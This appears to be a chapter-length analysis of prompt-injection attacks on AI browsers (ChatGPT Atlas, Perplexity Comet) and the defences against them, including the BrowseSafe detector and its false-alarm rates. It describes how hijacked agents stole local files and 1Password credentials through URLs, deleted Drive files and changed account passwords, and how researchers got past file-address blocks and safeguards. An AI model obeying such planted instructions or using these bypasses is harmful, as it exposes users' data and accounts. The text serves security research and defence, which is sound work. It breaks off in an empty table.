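On 24 October 2025, three days after Atlas's launch, the security company NeuralTrust showed that a broken web address pasted into the browser's omnibox could be used to give ChatGPT instructions. The omnibox accepted both addresses and prompts. When text looked like an address but didn't work as one, Atlas treated it as the user's own prompt.

### How Atlas told an address from a prompt

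Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, describes how the omnibox behaved. His account amounts to this procedure:

1. The user puts text in the omnibox and presses Enter.
2. Atlas checks whether the text is a valid web address.
3. If it is valid, Atlas opens the address.
4. If it isn't, Atlas sends the whole text to ChatGPT as a prompt.

The table runs three inputs through the procedure and compares the results with those of an ordinary browser.

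| Text in the omnibox | Valid address? | Atlas | Ordinary browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address of a news site | Yes | Opens the site | Opens the site |
| "How long should I boil an egg?" | No | Sends the question to ChatGPT | Searches the web |
| A malformed address that ends in an instruction | No | Sends everything to ChatGPT, including the instruction | Usually searches the web |

NeuralTrust's string started with "https:" and an invented domain name, but had a space after the first slash. According to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*, an error like this prevents the browser from recognising the string as a website to visit. The instruction came at the end, with plus signs between the words, so that it looked like the end of a long search address. It told the agent to follow only this instruction and visit a different site.

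SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* compares Atlas with Chrome, whose omnibox accepts both addresses and searches. A malformed address entered in Chrome usually produces a page of useless search results. Atlas instead sent such text to a model that could open websites and, in agent mode, use the user's accounts.

Training the model to put the user's request ahead of a stranger's would not have helped much, because the model received the attacker's text as the user's own request, as it did with CometJacking's prefilled links.

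In Jordà's account, the string gained the user's authority when Atlas could not read it as an address and treated it as a prompt instead. SecurityWeek incorrectly says that Atlas placed fewer restrictions on the string because it counted as an address.

### What NeuralTrust demonstrated

In NeuralTrust's one demonstration, someone entered the string in the omnibox and the agent opened NeuralTrust's website. This shows that the model could receive an instruction in a malformed address and act on it. Jordà doesn't report how many times he tried it.

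He also proposes two ways to abuse the flaw. In the first, an attacker puts the string behind a "Copy link" button, and a user who pastes it into the omnibox lands on a fake Google page that collects passwords. In the second, the string tells the agent to go to Google Drive and delete the user's Excel files. Jordà doesn't describe testing either one. The Hacker News correctly calls the copy-link trap hypothetical, but Information Security Buzz says NeuralTrust showed both attacks "in demonstrations".

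The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* is an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. It classes the finding as an incident in which harm has occurred, on the grounds that the flaw exists and someone could exploit it. By that reasoning, every working demonstration would count as harm. The entry doesn't identify anyone who lost a file or a password.

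Jordà's claim about safety checks also needs more support. He writes that Atlas interprets the embedded instructions "with fewer safety checks" and later that omnibox prompts "may receive fewer checks" than text from web pages. The weaker version is plausible, since there is good reason to trust what a user types, but the demonstration doesn't test it. Users often ask the agent to open harmless websites, so it might have done so under any set of checks. A better test would have put the same forbidden request in a web page and in the omnibox and compared the results.

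### How much the user had to do

The user had to copy the string, paste it into the omnibox and press Enter, whereas CometJacking needed a single click. Jordà writes that the user could also click the string to get it into the omnibox, but he doesn't explain how. Clicking a web link normally sends the address straight to the browser, and an invalid address leads nowhere. Tangermann writes that the attack requires copying and pasting.

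People often copy and paste web addresses, but mostly to send them to someone else. A person who clicks "Copy link" on a page has little reason to paste the link into their own browser, because they already have the page open. The recipient is a more likely victim. Many messaging programs make valid addresses clickable but may not recognise a malformed one, so the recipient would have to copy and paste it into their browser, as the attack requires.

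The instruction was visible in the omnibox before the user pressed Enter, so a careful reader could have noticed it. But few people read an address to the end, and a long one may not fit in the bar. SC Media points out that a user who copies the text with a copy button might not see the suspicious part until after submitting it.

Users may also not have expected the address bar to pass their text to an agent. OpenAI's help page *Browsing the Web with ChatGPT Atlas* describes the bar as "for URLs and search". Someone who knows that a mistyped address normally produces a search would see no danger in pressing Enter.

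### Whether Atlas would have asked first

Atlas's safeguards would probably have done little against the phishing page. Opening a website is a routine step for the agent, and Jordà mentions no request for approval in the demonstration. The agent couldn't use saved passwords, but in this scenario the user types the password. Atlas also did poorly in LayerX's phishing test, so it was unlikely to block the page.

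The attacker gains little over ordinary phishing, because they could put a valid link to the fake Google page behind the same button, and it would work in every browser. The malformed string's advantage is that it can begin with the exact name of a site the user trusts. But once the fake page opens, its real address appears in the address bar, as it would after any phishing link.

Deleting files is the more serious scenario, because opening an ordinary link can't make a browser go through someone's Google Drive. Atlas was also more likely to intervene in this scenario. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* tells users to switch to agent mode, which only paying subscribers had, when they want ChatGPT to click or carry out a multi-step task. If the string arrived in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT might have offered to start the agent, and the user could have declined.

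Jordà doesn't say which mode he used. The two modes were also less separate than the help page suggests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an improvement to automatic switching so that fewer users would "get stuck accidentally sending chat messages into agent mode". A user already in agent mode when they pasted the string would have had one less chance to stop the attack.

The attack next had to get past a confirmation. OpenAI says in its launch notes that it trained ChatGPT to ask before "many important actions", and its help page on ChatGPT agent lists confirmations for high-impact ones. Deleting a folder of spreadsheets should qualify. A confirmation would also have worked better here than in Guardio's shop test, where the user had asked for the purchase. A user who had only tried to open a web page would have good reason to refuse a request to delete files.

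But training the agent to ask is less reliable than a rule in the software, and the attacker can try wordings that make the deletion seem routine or already approved. It's unclear whether Google Drive was one of the sensitive sites on which Atlas required the user to watch the agent. Logged-out mode would have protected the files if the user had chosen it beforehand. Even if the agent deleted them, Google Drive normally keeps deleted files in its bin for thirty days. An instruction to share the files with an outsider could do more lasting damage, but Jordà doesn't discuss one.

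### Published on the day of discovery

According to Jordà's timeline, NeuralTrust identified and confirmed the flaw on 24 October 2025 and published it in a blog post the same day. The timeline has no entry for notifying OpenAI. Brave, by comparison, had waited twenty-six days before publishing its Reddit attack on Comet.

Immediate publication can make sense when users need a warning and can protect themselves. Atlas users could have protected themselves by checking pasted addresses before pressing Enter, but Jordà's recommendations are all for companies that build such browsers. His post also prints an example of the string that readers could adapt. LayerX, which published its attack on ChatGPT's memory three days later, left out the technical details. NeuralTrust sells security for AI agents and had a commercial interest in publishing while Atlas was in the news.

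The lack of notice probably did limited damage. The attack required the user to do something unusual, and anyone who pasted a mistyped address into Atlas could have noticed the behaviour it exploited. Still, giving OpenAI a few days' notice would have done users little harm and might have produced a fix, or at least an answer.

### OpenAI's reply and later changes

OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the finding. According to Tangermann, it did not answer The Register's request for comment. He and The Hacker News both quote the launch statement by OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey. But *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) dates that statement to 22 October, two days before NeuralTrust's post.

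Malwarebytes' *Atlas browser’s Omnibox opens up new privacy and security risks* (2025) compares the finding with OpenAI's published limits on agent mode. Those limits also date from the launch, and neither of Jordà's scenarios requires the agent to break them.

OpenAI's release notes up to 10 March 2026 mention no fix for malformed addresses. Several changes came close to the problem:

- The separate clipboard that the agent got on 28 October 2025 kept its clicks from planting a malicious string for the user to paste, but a button clicked by the user could still do so.
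- On 18 November, users gained the option of making Google their default search engine. If this also applied to failed addresses, the string would have produced a harmless search for anyone who chose the setting.
- On 21 January 2026, Atlas added an "Auto" mode that chose between ChatGPT and Google depending on the query. The user still left the decision to the software, and OpenAI didn't say how it handled a malformed address.

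OpenAI may have fixed the flaw without announcing it. Some entries in the notes list only "bug fixes", and OpenAI could have changed how the model on its servers responded to such strings. It announced a security update for the agent in December 2025, but attributes that update to attacks found in its own automated testing. If the flaw was still there when OpenAI retired Atlas, it will stay in any remaining copies.

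### Which remedies ordinary code can enforce

Jordà's first recommendation is strict parsing, which means checking the text against the formal rules for web addresses. Ordinary code can do this, but strict parsing alone would not have stopped the attack. Atlas had already rejected NeuralTrust's string as an address and then treated it as a prompt. A stricter check would reject more strings, and under the old procedure Atlas would treat all of those as prompts too.

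The important change is therefore to remove the silent fallback, as Jordà also recommends. If text starts with "https:" and fails the check, the browser can show an error and send nothing to the model. This takes a few lines of code and works however the attacker words the instruction. It would inconvenience people who paste an address and add a question about it, but the browser could offer them a button to send the text to ChatGPT.

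The rule is harder to apply when the attacker leaves out "https:". People often type a bare domain name to open a site, but they also ask questions that contain one. Code can tell many of these cases apart but will sometimes misclassify one. Jordà suggests standardising spaces and lookalike characters before deciding, which would help against disguised text but wouldn't show whether the user meant to open a site or ask a question.

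If users explicitly choose between "Navigate" and "Ask", the browser doesn't have to guess which they mean. When they choose "Navigate", it can keep all omnibox text from reaching the model. This adds a step to each question, or a second bar to a browser that OpenAI had designed around a single one. A vendor could limit the extra steps by requiring a choice only when the text is ambiguous. Someone who chooses "Ask" and pastes an attacker's text would still be exposed, but they would know that they were giving ChatGPT an instruction.

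Code can also enforce Jordà's proposal that the browser get the user's approval before an omnibox prompt leads the agent to use a tool or act on another site. The software would hold back the agent's command until the user clicked a button, regardless of the model's output. If the browser asked for approval on every website the agent opened, users would soon tire of it and click without reading. They would tolerate the requests better if these were limited to pasted text, or to actions such as deleting and sharing.

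Two other proposals depend on interpreting language. Jordà wants browsers to remove instructions from anything that resembles an address, and to block text that combines an address with a command. A simple filter could look for words like "visit" or "delete", but an attacker could use another language or phrase the command as a statement. His example string contains spelling mistakes, which a word list may miss even though a language model can usually interpret them correctly. He also suggests labelling each part of the text with its origin. Code can attach the labels reliably but can't guarantee that the model will take them into account.

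Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4, quoted in Information Security Buzz, calls mixing data and instructions a problem "as old as computers". The old solution of keeping them apart is available here because the assistant doesn't need to read an address that failed to open. Former Atlas users who moved to ChatGPT's Chrome extension already have much of this separation, because they type addresses in Chrome's bar and questions in ChatGPT's.

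## Comet: instructions in calendar invitations and emails

In October 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity found that asking Comet to accept a meeting could let an attacker steal data from files on the user's computer. Zenity published the attack on 3 March 2026, along with a second that took passwords from the password manager 1Password. Zenity (2026) calls the two attacks PerplexedBrowser and places them in a family of attacks on agentic browsers called PleaseFix, a play on ClickFix. Earlier attacks on Comet had taken data from online accounts, but none had read files on the user's computer.

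### From a meeting to the user's files

Browsers can open folders and documents on the user's computer through addresses that begin with "file://". This is fairly safe when only the user can decide to open such an address. In an agentic browser, access depends instead on "the agent's interpretation of intent", according to Zenity's Stav Cohen in CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*. When the researchers asked Comet to open a local folder, it did. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said in Jungco (2026), *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*, that Perplexity had not restricted the agent's access to the file system.

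Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how an outsider could use that access. The researchers set up two Google accounts and sent a job interview invitation from one to the other. The event description began with an ordinary agenda, followed by many blank lines and then the instructions, which a person would see only by opening the event and scrolling down.

The researchers had extracted Comet's standing instructions and studied how the browser presents a page to the model. Comet gives each button on a page an internal number, so they wrote a line of text in the same form, and the model treated it as a real button. They also wrote a fake reminder in the format Comet uses for reminders to its own model, claiming that the calendar's "Yes" button was broken. Adding one more word made Comet open the next site in the background, so the user would still see the calendar.

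The false button led to the researchers' website, where the instructions were in Hebrew because the researchers had found that a different language made it easier to get past Comet's safeguards. A real button on the site sent the agent to the computer's file system, where it had to search the folders as if on a treasure hunt. When it found the right file, it had to work out a "code" and put it in a web address. The code was the contents of the file, in this case made-up login details, and opening the address sent them to the researchers' server.

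Jungco repeats a description in which the attack prompt tells the agent to look for documents named "passwords". But Zenity Labs says the researchers avoided such words and referred to sensitive things indirectly.

This method suits small pieces of text, such as passwords and the keys programmers use to access online services. Zenity says an attacker could also have taken private photos, but a photo would not normally fit in a web address, and the demonstration involved only a text file.

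Zenity Labs says an attacker could refine the invitation on their own copy of Comet until it worked reliably, then send it to the victim once. Guardio used the same approach for its fake refund page. Zenity Labs doesn't report how often its finished invitation succeeded, so its reliability is hard to judge.

### What "zero-click" means here

Zenity calls both attacks zero-click, a term security researchers usually reserve for attacks that need no action by the victim, such as a message that takes over a phone as soon as it arrives. Zenity's invitation did nothing until the user asked Comet to handle it, and a user who clicked "Yes" in the calendar themselves would have been safe.

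Zenity says in its press release that the attack starts when a user asks the agent to perform a routine task, but also that "no prompts or user interaction are required". The second statement is true only after the request, when the user didn't have to click a link, open a file or approve a step. By that standard, Brave's Reddit attack was zero-click too, since the user only asked for a summary.

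The attack needs a request from the user, but this does little to prevent it, because invitations need a reply and replying is the kind of chore people give to an assistant. HashJack, by contrast, depended on the user asking a question after opening the link.

### Why Comet's warning came too late

Comet detected that something was wrong. In one version of the attack, it warned the user after it had sent the data. In another, which ran entirely in the background, it gave no warning. Zenity's companion post, *PerplexedBrowser*, reports that the attack took less than a minute and that Comet raised internal safety warnings during the run but had no safe way to stop.

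The browser sent the stolen text to the attacker's server as part of the address it requested, so the theft was complete before any page came back. A warning after that point could only prompt the user to change their passwords.

Neither post explains what triggered the warning. If the model raised it after reading the result of its last action, it came too late, because the browser had already acted. A useful check has to happen after the model issues a command and before the browser carries it out. The check could also have happened well before the final step, since accepting a meeting doesn't require searching the user's documents.

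As in Brave's attack, users had little reason to watch the agent's steps. The calendar stayed on screen, and Comet finally gave the kind of answer they expected.

### The fix and the ways around it

Zenity Labs gives these dates for the file attack:

- **22 October 2025:** Zenity reports the attack to Perplexity.
- **21 November:** Bugcrowd raises the severity to P1, its highest level.
- **4 December:** Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix.
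- **17 December:** The two companies discuss possible fixes and set up a direct channel.
- **23 January 2026:** Perplexity issues a first fix and asks Zenity to test it.
- **27 January:** Zenity finds that the original attack no longer works, but discovers a way around the fix. Perplexity starts on a second one the same day.
- **11 February:** Perplexity issues the second fix.
- **13 February:** Zenity confirms that it works.

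Zenity had planned to wait 90 days before publishing, and the first fix arrived three days after that period ended. When the fix proved incomplete, Zenity extended the delay to 120 days.

Perplexity's fix was a rule in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever the model reads or outputs. Zenity calls this kind of fix a hard boundary. Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, a study of the browser's code, found checks labelled "Hard Boundary" in the part that passes the model's requests to the functions that carry them out. An attacker can't get past such a check by manipulating the model, but can still look for an address that the check fails to recognise.

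Zenity bypassed Perplexity's first check by putting "view-source:" in front of the file address. This prefix tells a browser to show a page's source code instead of the finished page. When used with a local folder, it let the agent browse the same files as before. Zenity doesn't reproduce the check, but the bypass suggests that it only looked for addresses beginning with "file://".

After the confirmation on 13 February, Zenity reported a second bypass on a later page, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*. The researchers added a # and a file ending such as ".pdf" or ".html" to the address. The part after the # is a fragment, as in HashJack, so it doesn't change which file the browser opens. Zenity doesn't explain why the check allowed this address. Perhaps Perplexity had allowed the agent to read PDFs and saved web pages, and the check tested only the last few characters of the address.

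Zenity says it reported this bypass to Perplexity, but gives no date and doesn't say whether Perplexity has fixed it. In August 2026, SC Media reported that Perplexity had fixed Comet's access to local files, but didn't mention the bypasses.

Both bypasses worked because Perplexity had tried to define which addresses to block rather than which to allow. A rule that let the agent open only addresses beginning with "https://" or "http://" would have stopped both. Its main drawback is that users could no longer ask the agent to open a document saved on their computer, although they could still open it themselves.

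Even that rule would leave programs running on the user's computer exposed, because their addresses can also begin with "http://". Zenity reports that Comet opened such addresses freely. In one demonstration, the agent used Ollama and Open WebUI, two programs for running AI models at home, to give the attacker full control of the machine. This puts developers at more risk than most users, who don't run such programs. SC Media describes a demonstration at the Black Hat conference that used a calendar invitation to take over a PC in about five seconds, but it attributes the takeover to Comet's ability to read and write local files. It's unclear whether the two accounts describe the same attack.

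### The path through 1Password

In September 2025, Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership that brought 1Password's browser extension to Comet. In a forum discussion of the partnership, 1Password assured customers that neither Perplexity nor Comet had access to their information. But an agent working in the user's browser could open the vault, the encrypted store of the user's passwords, as the user, even if the partnership gave neither Perplexity nor Comet a key to it.

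Logging in to a 1Password account on a new device requires both the account password and a Secret Key, a code that the user's device generates and that 1Password can't recover. But once the user has unlocked the 1Password extension, it signs them in to the 1Password website automatically. Zenity Labs' second report titled *PerplexedBrowser* describes a set-up in which the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. During that time, the agent needed neither the password nor the key.

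This attack also began with a calendar invitation, but the researchers put the full instructions in the event description. They wrote them in a mix of Hebrew and English, as a story about a woman called Alice guiding her assistant. Comet went to the 1Password website, searched for a login, opened the entry and revealed the password. It then sent the username and password to the researchers' server in a web address, returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished the task.

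In a longer version, Comet took over the account. It opened the settings to change the account password. The extension filled in the current password, and Comet entered a new one that the researchers had chosen. 1Password then offered an Emergency Kit, a document for recovering access to the account. Comet took the Secret Key from it and sent the researchers the key and the account's email address. They then had everything they needed to log in on another device, and the owner no longer knew the password.

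Two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would have stopped the attacker from completing the takeover. Comet could still have read entries, because the user had already unlocked the vault. It could also still have changed the password, which might have locked the owner out. Zenity Labs doesn't discuss whether a hijacked agent could turn two-factor login off. On company accounts with single sign-on, where staff log in through their employer's system, Comet could have read entries but could not have changed the password without an administrator's approval.

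1Password concluded in November 2025 that the attack did not reveal a vulnerability in its product. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) calls it an "ecosystem-level risk" and lists several limits on what an agent could do. For example, the extension fills in a login only on the site it belongs to, and fills in only one entry at a time. The first limit made no difference in Zenity's attack, because the agent had gone to the real 1Password website. Zenity demonstrated the theft of one entry. The second limit would slow down a thief who wanted the whole vault, but the agent could repeat the steps for each entry.

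1Password chose to sign users in automatically and to leave its extension unlocked for hours. Those choices were reasonable when only a person could operate the browser, but they made Comet's task much easier. 1Password correctly says that nobody broke its encryption or got around its login.

### Which protections users must switch on

1Password published its advisory on 30 January 2026 and added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in. It also recommends a setting that makes the extension ask before filling in a password. On 13 February, Perplexity improved its detection of this type of injection, made confirmation of sensitive actions stricter and added a way to block the agent from chosen websites.

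| Protection | Active without user action? | Local files | Single vault entry | Account takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's block on file addresses | Yes | Protected, apart from any open bypass | No effect | No effect |
| Perplexity's better detection and stricter confirmation | Yes | May help | May help | May help |
| Keeping Comet's agent off the 1Password website | No | No effect | Protected | Protected |
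| Both 1Password settings together | No | No effect | Protected in Zenity's attack | Protected in Zenity's attack |
| Two-factor login for 1Password | No | No effect | No effect | Attacker can't log in |

Users need both 1Password settings because an attack could still succeed with only one. With automatic sign-in off, the agent would reach a login page, where the extension might still fill in the password. The second setting makes the extension ask the user first, in a window the agent can't see. Neither setting ends an existing session, so someone who had just signed in to the 1Password website by hand might still have been exposed.

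The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* warns that people who leave the settings unchanged remain at risk. Perplexity could have blocked the agent from the 1Password website by default with little loss to users, because few people want an AI to browse their vault and the extension can fill in passwords on other sites without that access. The attack works best on users who have never heard of it, who are also the least likely to change a setting.

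Zenity claims in a press release that Perplexity "addressed the underlying browser-side agent execution issue" before publication. Zenity's researchers claim more narrowly that Perplexity blocked access to local files and made injections harder, but that Comet could still mistake text in an invitation for part of the user's request.

### An email that deleted files from Google Drive

On 4 December 2025, the AI security company Straiker published an email attack on Comet. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes a user who has connected Comet to Gmail and Google Drive and asks it to check their email and complete all their recent organisation tasks. One email looks like a friendly note from a colleague and contains a numbered list of chores, such as tidying the Drive, deleting loose files or certain file types, and checking the result. Comet followed the list and moved the user's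 files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

Rousseau calls the attack a "Google Drive wiper." Her evidence shows files in Google Drive's trash, and she doesn't report that Comet emptied it. Her comparison to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which malware permanently destroyed data, is therefore too strong. A user who noticed within the usual thirty days could have restored everything. The danger is greater for someone who doesn't miss an old file until months later.

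She also argues that politeness helped the attack succeed, and that agents are less likely to object to deletion when it appears as one step in a tidy, courteous list. This is plausible, but she doesn't report the number of runs or a comparison with a blunt version of the same email. The study she cites tested how tone affects a chatbot's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and she acknowledges that it doesn't address agents.

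The user's request probably mattered more than the tone. Someone who tells an agent to carry out the tasks in their inbox has asked it to take instructions from emails, and anyone can send them an email. OpenAI also used a planted email that month to show how Atlas's agent could be made to send its user's resignation. As with Guardio's bank email, an agent that could tell the user's words from the email's text would still have to decide which requests to accept.

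A rule about the action would be more useful. Rousseau recommends that agents get explicit confirmation before they delete many files or empty the trash. Ordinary code can enforce this by counting the files. The confirmation should also name the email the task came from, because a user who sees only "Delete 40 files?" may assume it is part of the tidying they requested.

Rousseau doesn't mention reporting the attack to Perplexity or include a reply from the company. The stricter confirmation that Perplexity introduced in February 2026 may now interrupt such a deletion, but Zenity doesn't specify in its account which actions the change covers.

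## What Perplexity changed in Comet

On 22 October 2025, the day after Brave published its screenshot attack, Perplexity's security team described the browser's defences in a post, "Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet", according to PPC Land. The next month, the company released BrowseSafe, a model that checks what the agent reads for planted instructions. In October 2026, researchers from Perplexity and two universities published a successor, trained mostly on injections found on live websites.

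### From the page to the action

TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing* quotes the company as calling BrowseSafe "one layer in a broader defence approach". The layers come into play in this order:

1. When a tool returns a web page, an email or a file, BrowseSafe scans the raw content before the agent can use it.
2. The agent's tools have limited permissions by default, which restricts what a hijacked model can do.
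3. When the model orders a sensitive action, the browser asks the user first. Evoke Security (2025) gives sending an email, changing the calendar and placing an order as examples.
4. If Comet detects something suspicious, it tells the user.

Confirmation protects only the actions it covers, and Evoke's examples of those actions don't include opening a web address with data attached. The agent sent data out this way in most of the thefts demonstrated on Comet. A notice may also come too late, as it did in Zenity's file attack.

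### What Trail of Bits found before the launch

Perplexity had hired Trail of Bits to test the assistant in April 2025. The auditors began by mapping how data moved between the user's computer, which holds the cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which run the agent's sessions. The tools that fetch pages, control the browser and search its history all move data between the two, so an attacker who steers the model can use them to extract private data.

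Comet tended to obey four kinds of text: instructions for summarising a page, supposed security checks, fake system messages and fake messages from the user. Every exploit took the user's emails from Gmail. One used a page presented as an article in several parts, which the agent had to fetch and combine. One part's address redirected to Gmail, so the agent treated the inbox as part of the article.

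Another exploit used a fake system warning that the auditors had accidentally misspelled. When they corrected the spelling, Comet recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A vendor that tested only the correctly spelled version would have concluded that Comet was safe from this attack.

The audit report includes a statement by Perplexity's security lead that the gaps were closed before launch and refers to the company's later post and paper, but it doesn't list which weaknesses were fixed. Two of the four techniques worked again after launch. Guardio used a fake security check, in the form of a CAPTCHA, in August 2025, and Zenity put a fake system reminder in an invitation. Perplexity may have blocked the auditors' examples, but the agent still acted on similar text.

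### How BrowseSafe scans a page

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels any of the agent's tools whose output could contain text written by a stranger. Tools that fetch web pages, emails, calendar events or uploaded files get the label, while tools that only calculate generally don't. Each use of a labelled tool triggers a scan.

The detector is a version of the open language model Qwen3 that Perplexity trained further for this task. According to the model's documentation, *BrowseSafe*, it reads a page's HTML and outputs "yes" or "no". It reads the HTML rather than an AI-written summary because a summary could omit the attacker's instruction or already be influenced by it.

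The detector can process about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the system splits longer pages into chunks and scans them in parallel. If the detector flags any chunk, the system blocks the whole page. An attacker could try to spread an instruction over several chunks so that each looks harmless, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave to future research.

The scan runs while the main model plans its next step, which hides most of the delay. The model may already be working with a malicious page when the scan finishes, so the browser has to wait for its result before carrying out the next command.

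When the detector finds an attack, the system replaces the page with a short notice to the agent that the content was blocked. The notice leaves out the details because the agent might follow the instruction while explaining it to the user, and an attacker could use the explanation to improve the attack. Guardio confirmed the second risk in March 2026 by using Comet's reasoning to refine a phishing page.

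### The test set and the results

Perplexity built its test set, BrowseSafe-Bench, because earlier tests mostly used single-line injections in simple text. The researchers started with 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a working browser agent. They took text from real websites, put it into realistic HTML and added harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and code comments. Without these, the detector could have learned to flag any page with hidden code. They then inserted attacks into some of the pages, either in hidden code or by having a language model rewrite part of the visible text. The finished set had 14,719 pages, and they kept 3,680 of them for testing.

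BrowseSafe caught 84.1 per cent of the attacks and took less than a second per page. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, caught about 80 per cent when allowed to reason, but took 23 to 36 seconds. It also refused to classify more than 600 pages, and the researchers counted those refusals as alarms.

Zhang and colleagues say they set BrowseSafe to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless pages, but their results imply a rate of 1.7 per cent. They report a balanced accuracy of 91.2 per cent, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages passed. If BrowseSafe caught 84.1 per cent of attacks, it must have passed 98.3 per cent of harmless pages.

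Across more than 20 detection models, attacks in languages other than English were the hardest to catch, and polite or camouflaged wording was harder to catch than blunt commands. BrowseSafe itself did worst with unfamiliar hiding places. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.905 to 0.788 when it was tested on hiding places left out of its training. The paper doesn't cover malicious images, although Brave had published its screenshot attack a month earlier.

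### False alarms among a million pages

If Comet reads 1,000,000 pages and 100 of them contain an attack, BrowseSafe would catch 84 of the 100 at its published detection rate and miss 16. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless pages, it would raise 9,999 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 120 would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent, there would be about 17,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 200 would be real.

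On the test set, 97.8 per cent of BrowseSafe's alarms were correct, but judging by the figures, nearly half of the test pages were malicious. Attacks are much rarer on the open web, so most of the detector's alarms there are false.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet's. Between September 2025 and September 2026, an AI classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added about 549,000 pages that matched suspicious patterns and removed duplicates. Three language models then checked the remaining pages and confirmed injections on 58,036 of them. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about one in ten of its flags would have been right. The true share could be somewhat higher, because some of the duplicates may have been malicious.

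A false alarm stops the agent from reading a harmless page and may leave a task unfinished. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, an agent that reads 50 pages has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. This is why Perplexity accepted 16 missed attacks in 100. Zhang and colleagues say that a system that recovers better from false alarms could tolerate a rate of 5 or even 10 per cent and catch considerably more attacks.

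### Lasso's test

In December 2025, *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* reported that the detector had marked 36 per cent of test attacks as safe. Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025), who work for Lasso, which sells security for AI systems, ran BrowseSafe on their own server and gave it malicious requests inside HTML. It caught many plain requests but often missed disguised ones, such as those written in Pig Latin or spelled out with the NATO phonetic alphabet (Alpha, Bravo, Charlie).

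Dror and colleagues say that Comet already used BrowseSafe, but they tested the detector without an agent. For an attack to succeed, an agent would also have to decode the disguised request and obey it. Many language models can decode such text, so the danger is real, but the 36 per cent figure doesn't measure how often an attacker could hijack Comet. The figure also depends on Lasso's choice of disguises.

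Two of their other claims are doubtful. They write that, according to Perplexity's benchmarks, none of the attacks should have succeeded, but BrowseSafe missed about 16 per cent of attacks in Perplexity's own test. They also say that in almost every case the detector produced content showing that the attack had worked. Perplexity designed the detector to output only "yes" or "no", so it's unclear what that content was.

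Lasso had better grounds for criticising the marketing. Perplexity had told developers that they could "immediately harden their systems" without building protections from scratch, which is hard to reconcile with its description of BrowseSafe as one layer among several.

In TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026), Oxenberg recommends decoding disguised text and flattening the HTML before BrowseSafe scans it. Decoding would help against standard encodings, but an attacker can invent a new encoding and explain it to the agent on the page. Flattening may weaken detection, since BrowseSafe can perform worse on extracted text than on the full HTML, according to Perplexity's documentation.

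### Changes in 2026

In February 2026, after Zenity's report, Perplexity made changes to Comet, including stricter confirmation and the completed block on local files. In March, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, an adapted version of Perplexity's response to a US government request for information on the subject.

The October 2026 successor to BrowseSafe-Bench contains 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 of them with injections from live websites. Each attacked page is paired with a copy that is identical except that it lacks the injection. The researchers trained two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, to give the attacked page a higher score than its copy. Together the detectors are called BrowseSafe-Guard. Training on pairs made it harder for them to succeed by learning, for example, that attacks are common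 on forums.

The table applies their results to the same million pages, of which 100 are malicious. The detection rates follow from the accuracy and false-alarm figures that Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector and input | Attacks missed, of 100 | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe, HTML | 16 | 10,000 to 17,000 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 2 | 13,500 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, simplified text (Markdown) | 6 | 74,000 |
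| BrowseSafe-Guard, list of page elements (accessibility tree) | 8 | 57,700 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshot | 7 | 60,800 |

BrowseSafe used a different test, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. The new figures probably overstate performance too. An attack entered the live collection only if the classifier or the search patterns flagged the page and the three language models then identified the attack, so subtle attacks that got past all of them are missing. Each injection also had to appear in the screenshot, which probably excluded many of the hidden-text attacks that Brave used against Comet.

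Even so, the screenshot detector addresses a weakness that BrowseSafe had left open for a year. It's unclear whether Comet uses it.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well models without a separate detector resist attacks. Injections copied unchanged succeeded in at most 4 per cent of tasks. When software rewrote each failed injection using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts, success rates rose to 31 per cent against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 79 and 95 per cent against five other models. These results support the argument in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) that there is "no way to block" prompt injections "as a class".

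The study also supports using a separate model only to detect attacks. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised the attack when asked to look for one. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with scam websites.

### Which attacks the layers address

The table shows how the two main layers apply to the attacks on Comet. Most entries are inferred from how the layers work, because no outside researcher has published a full retest with all the layers in place.

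| Attack | Scan of incoming content | Confirmation by the user |
|---|---|---|
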